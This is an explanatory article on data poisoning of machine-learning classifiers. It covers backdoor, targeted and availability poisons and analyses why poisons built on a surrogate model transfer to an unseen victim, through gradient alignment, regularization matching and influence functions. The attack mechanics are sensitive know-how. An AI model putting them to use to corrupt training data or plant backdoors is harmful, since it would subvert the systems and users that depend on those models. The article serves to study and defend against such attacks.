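# Why poisoning attacks transfer between surrogate and victim models

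## What it means for a poison to transfer

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or adds some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because developers build large datasets by scraping the web or collecting user uploads, and nobody can check every item. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 28 organizations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

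The attacker usually cannot see the victim, the model under attack, because someone else chooses the network and trains it on data that is already poisoned. So the attacker builds the poison against a surrogate, a stand-in model that they train or download. A poison transfers when it has its intended effect on a victim that differs from the surrogate. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) calls the victim the "target", but most work on deep networks uses that word for a test input whose prediction the attacker wants to change.

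### What attackers want

A targeted poison changes a model's prediction on one chosen input without changing its other predictions. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner. The attacker slightly alters a few of the training images so that the scanner will classify one particular bag as safe. The scanner does well on every routine check and fails only on that bag.

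An availability poison lowers a model's accuracy on all inputs until the model is useless. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an early case in which researchers fed a spam filter "spam" messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter began to block legitimate mail.

A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST lists as the first backdoor attack, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and relabels them as a class they choose. The victim model classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns any image with the patch to that class. Unlike the other two attackers, a backdoor attacker must also alter the input at test time.

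Papers commonly limit the attacker in two ways. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter or add, often 1% or less for targeted poisons. The perturbation bound, written epsilon, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, commonly 8 on a scale of 255. A tight bound is meant to keep the attack clean-label, so that a person who looks at a poisoned picture labeled "dog" still sees a dog.

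### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker picks the data, training turns the data into a model, and only then does the attacker's success or failure show. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, write this as one optimization problem nested inside another. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a parrot, $x_t$, to come out as a dog, $y_{\text{adv}}$. The best set of poison images $X_p$ is then

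$$X_p^* = \arg\min_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(X_c \cup X_p, Y;\, \theta\big).$$

In the right-hand problem, the victim looks for the weights $\theta$ that best fit the clean images $X_c$ and the poisons together, with their labels $Y$. The attacker wants those weights to label the parrot "dog", which is the left-hand problem. Attacks with other goals use a different left-hand loss. For an availability poison, the attacker maximizes the loss on clean validation data. For a backdoor, the loss covers inputs that carry the trigger.

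Evasion, the better-studied attack, has only one level. There the attacker changes an input at test time to fool a model whose weights are already fixed, and a single gradient shows which change to the input raises the loss fastest. A poison acts on the attacker's loss only through the weights that training will produce. Its gradient therefore contains the term

$$\left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial X_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}},$$

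whose first factor records how the final weights would move if a poisoned pixel changed. For simple learners such as logistic regression, Demontis and colleagues compute that factor exactly. They use the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the optimum, differentiate that condition, and invert the matrix of second derivatives. For a deep network the exact calculation is out of reach, since it would mean differentiating through the whole training run.

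Transfer is also difficult because a deep network has no single optimum for training to find. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats the resulting uncertainty about retraining as the main obstacle to poisoning, since a different starting point, algorithm or architecture can lead to quite different weights, on which the poison may have no effect. When Huang and colleagues built poisons on one surrogate network, the poisons overfitted to its weights at that moment in training and failed to steer freshly initialized networks. They then looked only two training steps ahead, but from 24 surrogates at different stages of training, restarting each from new random weights when its run ended. By Geiping and colleagues' count, this takes as much computation as 8,893 passes of ordinary training through the dataset.

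Transfer therefore matters even to a well-informed poisoner. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box when they know almost nothing, and gray-box in between. In evasion, a white-box attacker has the weights of the model they are attacking. But when a victim trains a deep network from scratch, meaning all its layers from a new random start, those weights don't exist yet when the poisoner acts. Geiping and colleagues let their attacker know the victim's architecture but not its initialization, the order of its training batches or its random cropping and flipping of images. Even with that knowledge, the attacker needs a poison that works on a model they have never had access to.

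### How a victim can differ from its surrogate

The smallest difference between a surrogate and a victim is the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The seed alone can change whether an attack succeeds on an individual target, so Huang and colleagues train six victims on every set of poisons.

The surrogate and victim may also be trained on different data. In the black-box setting of Demontis and colleagues, the attacker gathers a separate dataset, ideally from the same distribution as the victim's. The amount of data matters too, but its effect depends on the attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poison budget at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. The success rate of convex polytope, a targeted attack, fell from 100% to 26%, while that of a clean-label backdoor attack rose from about 6% to 92%.

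Transfer can also depend on the training recipe, which includes the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, and any augmentation, such as random crops and flips. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added standard normalization and augmentation, the success rate of the same backdoor attack dropped from 86% to 1%. But MetaPoison's poisons lost only part of their effect under augmentation or large changes in learning rate, so not all poisoning attacks are this fragile.

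Regularization, the penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too freely, is part of the training recipe, but it deserves separate mention because one of the main theories of transfer depends on it. Demontis and colleagues train each kind of classifier with strong and weak regularization, and call the results low-complexity and high-complexity models, respectively. They warn that such comparisons make sense only within one learning algorithm, since a support vector machine and a neural network can both be called "complex" and still have little in common.

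A poison built on one architecture can fail almost completely on another. Feature collision is a targeted attack that alters training images until a network represents them internally almost as it represents the target. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 92% of the time on the AlexNet variant used to build the poison and 4% of the time on a ResNet-18, a more modern image network. Transfer between two architectures can also work better in one direction than the other. Huang and colleagues found that poisons built on a ResNet20 worked far better on a VGG13 than poisons built on a VGG13 did on a ResNet20, and suggest that VGG13's lack of batch normalization may be the reason. Resemblance between the two networks is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain the difference.

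Finally, victims differ in how much of the network they train. Many developers download a trained network, freeze its feature extractor (the layers that turn an image into features) and train only a last layer on their own data. If the attacker has downloaded the same extractor, surrogate and victim are nearly the same model. Others train every layer, starting either from the downloaded weights or from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, on several kinds of victims. They used two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

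| Victim | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same frozen extractor as the surrogate | 85% | 100% |
| Frozen extractor with another architecture | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| All layers trained from scratch | 2.3% | 44% |

The attack's success rate falls steeply from the first row to the second on both datasets. The third row is harder to interpret because the from-scratch victims on TinyImageNet all had the surrogate's architecture, while those on CIFAR-10 had three different ones. Even where the architectures matched, though, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 3%. One dataset is not enough to show that retraining always hurts the attacker more than a change of architecture does.

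### How researchers measure transfer

For targeted poisons, the measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the victim gives the target the attacker's chosen label. Huang and colleagues compute it from 60 victims, six for each of ten targets, and do not count any other wrong label as a success. Small samples make these rates noisy. With the 100 trials that Schwarzschild and colleagues run for most experiments, a rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. With the 30 trials of the original feature-collision experiments, it would be about nine.

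Backdoors also have a success rate, measured on inputs that carry the trigger. Researchers consider it alongside accuracy on clean inputs, since a backdoor that ruins the model is easy to notice. The size of the trigger alone can change the success rate. One attack in the same benchmark succeeded 20% of the time with a patch three pixels wide and 33% of the time with a patch five pixels wide.

An availability poison succeeds to the extent that it lowers the victim's accuracy on clean test data. Demontis and colleagues define transfer as the victim's loss on clean validation data after training on the poison, and they build their theory on a linear approximation of that loss.

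All of these depend on how strong the attack was to begin with. To separate strength from transfer, Demontis and colleagues divide the victim's test error under the transferred attack by its error under a white-box attack. A ratio of one means the attacker lost nothing by using a surrogate. Some of their ratios for poisoning exceed one, which they attribute to the optimization finding better poisons on smoother surrogates than on the victim itself. A weak attack can also have a high ratio. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with frozen extractors, the clean-label backdoor attack succeeded slightly more often against unknown victims than against the known one, but both rates were in single digits. For a deep network trained from scratch, the white-box error is itself uncertain, because the best available substitute is the result on a victim with the surrogate's architecture and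 training recipe but a new seed.

Even for the same attack, reported success rates can differ widely. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, give convex polytope a 50% success rate in black-box tests at a budget of 1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues found less than 10% at the same budget. Their attacker had one surrogate and a perturbation bound of 8, while the original experiments used several surrogates and a bound of 25.5.

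Transfer results for attacks with different goals have no common scale, so a 40% success rate for a targeted poison and a 40-point loss of accuracy from an availability poison don't show which transferred better. A good targeted poison leaves overall accuracy unchanged, so it would count as a complete failure if scored as an availability poison. An availability poison that ruins a classifier will make it mislabel most targets, but seldom with one chosen label. The amount of poisoned data also differs. Demontis and colleagues let poisons reach 20% of the training data, while He and colleagues note that attackers who want to make a deep network useless commonly perturb all or most of the dataset. Accuracy also bottoms out at a different level in a two-class problem than in a ten-class one.

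### Six explanations

Researchers have offered six explanations of why poisons sometimes transfer, each based on a different similarity between surrogate and victim. Some of the explanations are compatible, since two models that rely on the same features may well have similar gradients too.

One explanation is that the surrogate's and victim's gradients are aligned, so a change to the data or the weights that helps the attacker against one model also helps against the other. A second is that a poison transfers best when the two models have similar complexity, meaning similar freedom to fit their training data. A third is that the models share a feature space, in which both place the poisons close to the target, so a last layer trained on the poisons also mislabels the target. A fourth involves non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a tiny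 change to the input can reverse. If both models learn the same ones, a poison made of such patterns misleads both. The shortcut explanation requires only that both models tend to learn whatever is easiest, such as a faint pattern that the attacker ties to each label, instead of the content of the images. Finally, He and colleagues attribute transfer to flat loss landscapes. The surrogate and victim may end training with different weights, as long as both sets lie in a region where the attacker's loss stays low throughout.

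## The view that aligned gradients explain transfer

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer by how closely the direction that most harms the surrogate matches the one that most harms the victim. The attacker changes the data in the first direction, and the harm to the victim depends on this match and on how sensitive the victim is to begin with. They derive this for evasion, where the weights stay fixed and the algebra is short, then argue that the same derivation carries over to poisoning. The argument is hard to dispute for evasion as long as the changes are small, but for poisoning it also needs assumptions about training that regularized logistic regression satisfies and deep networks don't.

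### The derivation for evasion

Take a test input $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a victim with weights $\theta$. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input to raise the victim's loss $\ell$. If the change is small, the loss responds almost linearly:

$$\ell(x+\delta, y;\theta) \approx \ell(x,y;\theta) + \delta^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta).$$

The vector $g$ is the victim's input gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when one pixel or feature increases. The attacker can't compute $g$ without the victim, but they can compute the surrogate's input gradient, $\hat g$, at the same input. Suppose the change may be at most $\epsilon$ long, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. The change that most raises the surrogate's linearized loss is then a step of length $\epsilon$ along $\hat g$:

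$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\, \frac{\hat g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert}.$$

Substituting this step into the victim's linearized loss gives the increase that the transferred attack achieves:

$$\Delta\ell = \epsilon\, \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \epsilon \cdot \lVert g\rVert \cdot \cos(\hat g, g).$$

The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. Since a cosine is at most 1, the increase can't exceed $\epsilon \lVert g\rVert$, which a white-box attacker would achieve by stepping along $g$ itself.

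Suppose that inputs have two features, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and the surrogate's input gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The attacker therefore changes the input by (0.06, 0.08). This change affects three possible victims as follows.

| Victim's input gradient | Cosine with the surrogate's | Loss increase from transfer | White-box increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
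| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

An attack built on the surrogate does only 4% less damage than a white-box attack to either victim with a cosine of 0.96, but it barely raises the loss of the one with the short gradient. The victim with gradient (4, −3) is as vulnerable as any to a white-box attack, yet this change leaves its loss the same because the increase through one feature cancels the decrease through the other. The loss of a victim with gradient (−4, −3) would fall by 0.48.

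With more features, a much lower cosine can still indicate real agreement. Two random directions in the 784-pixel space of small digit images typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, and it gives the attacker 30% of the white-box increase. The attacker could get the full increase with a change about three times as large, provided the loss stays roughly linear that far.

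The cosine comes from measuring the change as straight-line distance. Attacks on images more often cap the change to each pixel, and then the best linear attack moves every pixel up or down by the full $\epsilon$, depending on the sign of its gradient. In the example, the attacker would add 0.1 to both features. The loss would rise by 0.7 for the victim with gradient (4, 3), the same as in a white-box attack, and by 0.1 for the victim with gradient (4, −3), even though the cosine is zero. Under this bound, the two gradients need to agree in sign, above all on the features the victim is most sensitive to. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of alignment depends slightly on the kind of bound.

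### The measures S, R and V

Demontis and colleagues use the two factors of the formula as measures. S is the length of the victim's input gradient, $\lVert g\rVert$. It depends only on the victim, and multiplying it by $\epsilon$ gives the white-box increase. They expect S to shrink with stronger regularization, because a strongly regularized model learns a smoother function. R is the cosine between the surrogate's and the victim's input gradients, and it equals the fraction of the white-box increase that remains after transfer. Both measures vary from input to input, so Demontis and colleagues average them over many inputs in their experiments.

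They add a third measure, V, which does not come from the formula. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples $D$ from the same distribution:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(x,y;\hat\theta)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(x,y;\hat\theta)\big]^2 .$$

V matters because attackers rarely take one straight step. They recompute the gradient many times and climb the surrogate's loss until it stops rising. If the loss surface is bumpy, the climb can end on a small peak that exists only because of the particular examples in the surrogate's training set. A victim trained on other examples probably lacks that peak. V measures this risk only roughly, because it would also be large if retraining raised or lowered the whole surface by a constant, which wouldn't move any of the peaks.

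The attacker can estimate V without access to the victim, but needs the victim's gradient to compute S and R. As with complexity, comparing S or V makes sense only within one learning algorithm. However, an attacker can use R to rank different algorithms, such as a support vector machine and a neural network, as surrogates for the same victim.

The evasion result only partly explains transfer. Within the linear approximation, R equals the surviving fraction of the attack by construction, so saying that attacks transfer when R is high nearly restates the definition. The formula identifies what has to agree between two models, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. Shared features, or a shared tendency to learn easy patterns, could explain the similarity.

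### Carrying the derivation over to poisoning

For an availability poison, the loss in question is $L_{\text{val}}$, the victim's loss on clean validation data after training. If the attacker starts with a poison point $x_p$ and moves it by $\delta$, the same linear approximation gives

$$L_{\text{val}}(x_p + \delta) \approx L_{\text{val}}(x_p) + \delta^\top \nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}} .$$

This has the same form as the evasion formula, so the gain is again $\epsilon$ times the length of the victim's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the victim's and surrogate's gradients, and the numbers in the table still apply. But the gradient is now the response of the loss on clean data, after retraining, to a change in one training point. We call it the poison gradient to distinguish it from the input gradient used in evasion.

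Computing it means differentiating the condition that the training loss has zero gradient at the trained weights $\theta^*$. If the attacker moves the poison slightly, the weights have to move too, so that the condition still holds:

$$\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} + \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}} = 0 .$$

Solving for the movement of the weights, and multiplying by the effect of that movement on the validation loss, gives the poison gradient:

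$$\nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}} = -\,\big(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}} .$$

The last factor in the formula, $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$, is a parameter gradient, the direction of weight change that would most increase the loss on clean data.

The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes this factor as the resistance of the other training points. A poison can move the weights only a little where the loss curves sharply, because moving them further would worsen the fit to many other examples, but it can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. For example, a push of one unit moves the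 weights by 0.1 where the curvature is 10, and by 10 where the curvature is 0.1.

The first factor, $\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}$, has one entry for each pair of a poison feature and a weight. Each entry measures how fast the gradient of the training loss with respect to that weight changes as the feature changes. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against the gradient.

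This way of computing the gradient predates the theory of transfer. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) obtains a poisoning gradient by differentiating the conditions that hold at the end of training. Koh and Liang derive the same expression with the loss on a single test point in place of the validation loss, so the algebra also covers targeted poisons. Some models need an extra term in the gradient. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) that a support vector machine with a kernel can use stored training points to make predictions, so a poison can also affect the validation loss directly.

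The Hessian is the main difference from evasion, and it includes the regularization penalty. For logistic regression, Demontis and colleagues write it as the identity matrix plus a data term that gets more weight as regularization weakens. As a simplified example, suppose a model has two weights, each affected equally strongly by a different feature of the poison, and the validation loss has parameter gradient (1, 1). The data contribute a curvature of 9 for one weight and 0 for the other. If the penalty adds 1 to each, the curvatures are 10 and 1, and the poison gradient points along (0.1, 1). If the penalty adds 100, the curvatures are 109 and 100, and the gradient points along roughly (0.009, 0.01). Only the penalty differs between the two models, but the cosine between their poison gradients is 0.80, and the strongly regularized model's gradient is about 74 times shorter. In practice,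 the penalty would also change the trained weights, and therefore the other two factors in the poison gradient. Still, the example suggests why Demontis and colleagues found that the best poisoning surrogates are generally about as strongly regularized as the victim.

In evasion, S measures how sensitive a finished model is to changes in a test input, while in poisoning it measures how sensitive the whole training process is to changes in a training point. Demontis and colleagues expect regularization to reduce both sensitivities, but they do not necessarily change together. A backdoor attack depends on both because it alters both training and test data. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) penalized large gradients of the loss with respect to the input while training image networks. The penalty made backdoors less successful but also reduced accuracy on clean images.

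### Small changes to the data, large changes to the model

The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the change. In evasion, the attacker directly controls the size of the change. The approximation can stay accurate even for fairly large changes if the model is linear or has little curvature, as strongly regularized models tend to.

The approximation also needs the change in the weights to be small, but a poisoner controls only the change to the data. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) question what would justify this assumption, noting that the change in the weights can be arbitrarily large even in linear regression. This is because the formula multiplies the poison's effect on the gradient by the inverse Hessian, which magnifies it 1,000 times along a direction with a curvature of 0.001. The weights may also not change smoothly.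 In a support vector machine, only some training points determine the boundary between the classes, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) derives its gradient by assuming that this set of points stays the same. If a poison moves far enough to change the set, the gradient that the attacker was following is no longer valid.

The approximation also covers only part of what an availability attacker does. Muñoz-González and colleagues start each poison as a copy of a training point with the wrong label, and then move it. The formula estimates the gain from moving the point, but not the harm done by inserting a mislabeled example. The derivation also requires both the set of poisons and the change to each to be small, but attackers usually insert more than one poison and make changes large enough to see. Some of Demontis and colleagues' poisoned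 digits, for example, look different from the originals.

Some results conflict with the linear formula. R is a cosine, so a transferred attack should never beat a white-box one, but some of Demontis and colleagues' transferred poisons did. They compared classification errors rather than loss, so the result isn't an exact test of the bound. But their explanation, that smoother surrogates can yield better poisons, implies that the outcome depends on the whole optimization and not just on the gradients at its starting point.

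Muñoz-González and colleagues' experiments raise another difficulty. They built availability poisons on a neural network with ten hidden neurons and on two linear classifiers, then tested them on the other models. A cosine is the same in both directions, so under the formula any difference between the two directions of transfer must come from the victims' sensitivity. On their spam data, white-box poisoning raised the linear classifiers' error to as much as 30% and the network's to 25%, which suggests that the linear classifiers were at least as sensitive. Poisons should therefore have transferred from the network to the linear classifiers at least as well as the other way, but they transferred less well. V could account for this if the network was the less stable surrogate, but the explanation would then depend on a term added to the theory rather than on S and R, which come from the derivation.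 The experiment was also small, with 100 training examples in each of ten random splits.

### Why deep networks break the derivation

Calculating the poison gradient requires assuming that the poisoned data determine a single set of trained weights, and that a slight change in the poison shifts those weights only slightly. This holds if the training loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point), as it is for logistic regression with a standard penalty. Demontis and colleagues mention in a footnote that the solution may not be unique, as is normal for a deep network.

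In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) used the inverse-Hessian formula to predict how removing one training example would change the test loss, then removed it and retrained. The predictions matched well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. When they split the discrepancy into five parts, the error from linearizing was at least ten times smaller than the main parts for most networks. Most of the discrepancy arose because the formula describes a different situation from real retraining. It starts from the already trained weights, keeps the new weights close to them, and assumes that the original training had fully converged.

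The formula roughly describes a victim who takes the surrogate's weights and trains them a little further on poisoned data, but not one who starts again from random weights. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this difference in *Infusion*. They used an approximate version of the poison gradient to alter 100 of 45,000 training images, then repeated only the last of a small ResNet's ten passes through the data. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average. That class became the network's prediction in 37% of trials, compared with 10% before the attack. The effect weakened as they repeated more of the training. They attribute the decline to the first-order approximation, since longer retraining gives the model more chances to recover and lets the higher-order effects it ignores build up. Transfer between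 the ResNet and a simpler convolutional network was weak, and generally better from the simpler network to the ResNet than in reverse.

Inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. A network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Attackers can avoid computing the inverse because they need only its product with one vector, which iterative methods can approximate without storing the full matrix.

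A more basic problem is that the Hessian may have no inverse. When a network has more weights than its data can determine, the weights can move in some directions without changing the training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the formula divides by zero. In the two-weight example, this would happen without the regularization penalty. If training stops early, some curvatures can also be negative. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, describe the formula as undefined for such networks. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvatures, then adds a small positive number to every curvature. Bae and colleagues show that this amounts to penalizing any move away from the current weights. The poison gradient then exists, but its size along the flat directions depends mostly on the number the attacker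 chose to add, and the victim's training contains no such penalty.

Muñoz-González and colleagues treat training as a fixed number of gradient steps, 200 for their small network, and trace the poison's effect backward through them, so they don't need a perfectly trained model or an invertible Hessian. But the resulting gradient depends on the particular training run. Two victims that differ only in their random seed can therefore have different poison gradients, and a surrogate's gradient may align better with one than with the other.

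Demontis and colleagues still considered efficient availability attacks on neural networks an open problem when they tested their theory. They built their poisons on support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, and used neural networks only as victims. Their evidence that alignment of poison gradients correlates with transfer therefore comes from models with convex training losses.

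Damping suggests a simpler approach for deep networks. As the damping grows, differences in curvature stop mattering and, as Dixon and colleagues note, the formula reduces to a comparison of parameter gradients. The attacker then only shapes the poison so that each training step on it pushes the weights in the desired direction, without predicting where training will end. Geiping and colleagues' attack on networks trained from scratch is based on this idea.

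## The view that model complexity and regularization decide

An attacker can't compute the victim's poison gradient, but they can choose how strongly to regularize the surrogate. If regularization largely determines which poisons transfer, the attacker can use it as a practical guide, unlike gradient alignment. The advice to match the victim's regularization comes from experiments with availability poisons that Demontis and colleagues published in 2019. Their results support it as a rule of thumb for simple classifiers. But the victim's regularization may change in response to the poison, and then the attacker no longer knows what to match.

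### The 2019 experiments

The first dataset consisted of the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each victim trained on 500 images, to which the attacker added up to 125 poisons, or 20% of the enlarged training set. The second dataset came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of famous people. The classifier trained on 300 images to tell the most photographed person from five others. Demontis and colleagues repeated both experiments on ten random splits of the data.

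They built poisons on strongly and weakly regularized versions of four kinds of surrogate: linear support vector machines (SVMs), SVMs with a kernel that allows curved boundaries, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. Neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, served only as victims.

White-box attacks generally harmed weakly regularized victims more than strongly regularized victims of the same kind. The SVM illustrates why, because its training gives each data point a weight between zero and a cap, C, and the poison gradient is proportional to the poisoning point's weight. Weak regularization means a high cap. On the digits, C was 100 for the weakly regularized linear SVM and 0.01 for the strongly regularized one, so a single poisoning point could have far more influence on the first.

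The best surrogate for a given victim was usually one with similar regularization. Its poison gradients were better aligned with the victim's, and the two models tended to share local optima, the points where an attack stops improving. However, strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates were an exception and seemed to transfer better to linear victims. In evasion attacks, strongly regularized surrogates were instead better on average across all victims.

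Demontis and colleagues explain the difference through V, the variance of the surrogate's loss when the attacker retrains it on fresh data. In evasion, strong regularization helps by lowering V. In poisoning, V was already low for most classifiers, so alignment mattered more. But this doesn't explain why SVM surrogates with higher V transferred better. They may have done so because they matched the victim's regularization. Weakly regularized victims lose the most accuracy, so they affect a surrogate's average score most. The surrogates that match them are also weakly regularized and tend to have high V.

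On this account, complexity and gradient alignment are compatible explanations, because regularization affects transfer largely by changing the direction of the poison gradient. Matching the victim's regularization is therefore a way to improve alignment without access to the victim model.

The random forests resisted poisoning, and so did the neural networks when the poisons came from strongly regularized linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that models with a large capacity can fit a few odd examples without changing how they classify the rest. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the greater vulnerability of weakly regularized victims, since weak regularization also leaves a model freer to fit odd examples. The forest result also doesn't show that forests are hard to poison, because every poison came from another kind of model and there was no white-box attack on forests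 for comparison. The theory can't predict the result either, because a forest's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient from which to compute S or R. In evasion tests on the same digits, transferred attacks fooled forests easily. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

### Why some transferred attacks beat white-box attacks

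The linear bound can't explain why some transferred poisons beat white-box ones, because it describes only a single small step. The attack increases the validation loss over many steps, so even with white-box access it can end at a low local maximum near its starting point.

Suppose an attacker moves a poison along a line, starting at position 0. The victim's validation loss rises to 0.4 at position 1, dips, and then rises to 0.9 at position 5. A white-box attacker who follows the victim's gradient stops at position 1. A more strongly regularized surrogate might have a smoother loss with a single peak at position 5. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient moves the poison past the dip to position 5, where the victim's loss is 0.9. The surrogate's gradient leads to the better poison even though it points in the opposite direction to the victim's as the poison enters the dip.

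The poisoned digits are consistent with this explanation. Those built on weakly regularized SVMs had barely changed from their starting images, as expected if the attack had stopped at a nearby peak, while those built on strongly regularized SVMs had changed visibly.

An attacker could therefore cause a higher error than the white-box error in these experiments. A surrogate can look excellent when the white-box attack it is compared with got stuck early in a local optimum. Starting the white-box attack from several points would make the comparison fairer, and Demontis and colleagues did use a second starting point in their evasion attacks on nonlinear classifiers. Local optima also limit the advice to match the victim's regularization, because an attacker with a smoother surrogate may find a more damaging poison even if the surrogate's gradients are less well aligned with the victim's.

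### What the significance tests show

For each learning algorithm, Demontis and colleagues tested whether strongly and weakly regularized versions led to different errors. One test compared the two versions as victims of white-box attacks, and the other compared them as surrogates, using their average success across victims. The p-values were as follows.

| Algorithm | Digits, as victim | Digits, as surrogate | Faces, as victim | Faces, as surrogate |
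|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.02 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| SVM with kernel | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.11 |

Each test counts how often one version beats the other in the ten splits. A two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.002 whether the strongly regularized surrogate wins all ten or loses all ten. A significant result therefore shows that the two surrogates differ, but only the errors show which is better. For the digits, the SVM surrogates with higher V did better, yet their p-values look just like those from the evasion experiments, where the surrogates with lower V did better.

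On the face data, the surrogate's regularization made no significant difference for any algorithm. Demontis and colleagues think the smaller training sets are probably the reason. The test also has little power with only ten splits, since one version of the surrogate could do better on eight of them and the p-value would still be 0.11.

The test averages over all victims, so neither outcome directly shows whether the best surrogate is one that matches the victim. If strongly regularized surrogates were much better against strongly regularized victims and equally worse against weakly regularized ones, the averages would show no difference. The stronger evidence for matching is that alignment correlated with the share of the white-box error that survived transfer, and that alignment tended to be higher when regularization matched.

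### When the victim chooses its regularization again

Demontis and colleagues kept each victim's regularization fixed as they added poison. Xiao and colleagues did the same in 2015 and found linear classifiers very vulnerable under every kind of regularization penalty they tried. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano et al., 2020) argues that such experiments understate how much regularization protects against poisoning. Developers normally choose the penalty strength that works best on validation data, so if poison makes a weak penalty work badly, they will choose a stronger one.

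A small example shows the effect. A model predicts $y$ as $wx$, and has ten clean training points, all with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. With a penalty of strength $c$ on the squared weight, training gives

$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + c}.$$

The attacker adds one point and may set each of its values anywhere between −5 and 5. The most damaging choice is $x = 5$, $y = -5$, whatever the penalty. The squared error on clean data is then $(1-w)^2$:

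| Penalty | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.04 |
| Fixed at 100 | 0.83 | 1.23 |
| Chosen again on clean validation data | 0 | about 1 |

With no regularization penalty, one poisoned point moves the weight from 1 to −0.43. A fixed penalty of 100 limits this movement, but the model then performs poorly even without an attack. A developer who chooses the penalty using clean validation data will choose no penalty when there is no poison and a very large one when there is. In both cases, the resulting model performs at least as well as it would with either fixed choice.

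Carnerero-Cano and colleagues build this response into the attacker's problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{X_p}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(X_p,\lambda)\big), \qquad \theta^*(X_p,\lambda) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(\theta; X_c \cup X_p) + \frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The exponential keeps the penalty positive for any value of $\lambda$. The attacker chooses the poisons to raise the loss on clean validation data, while the developer chooses $\lambda$ to lower the same loss. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues approximate the solution by working backward through training to compute how the poisons and $\lambda$ affect this loss, as Muñoz-González and colleagues did for poisons alone. They then adjust the poisons to increase the loss and $\lambda$ to decrease it.

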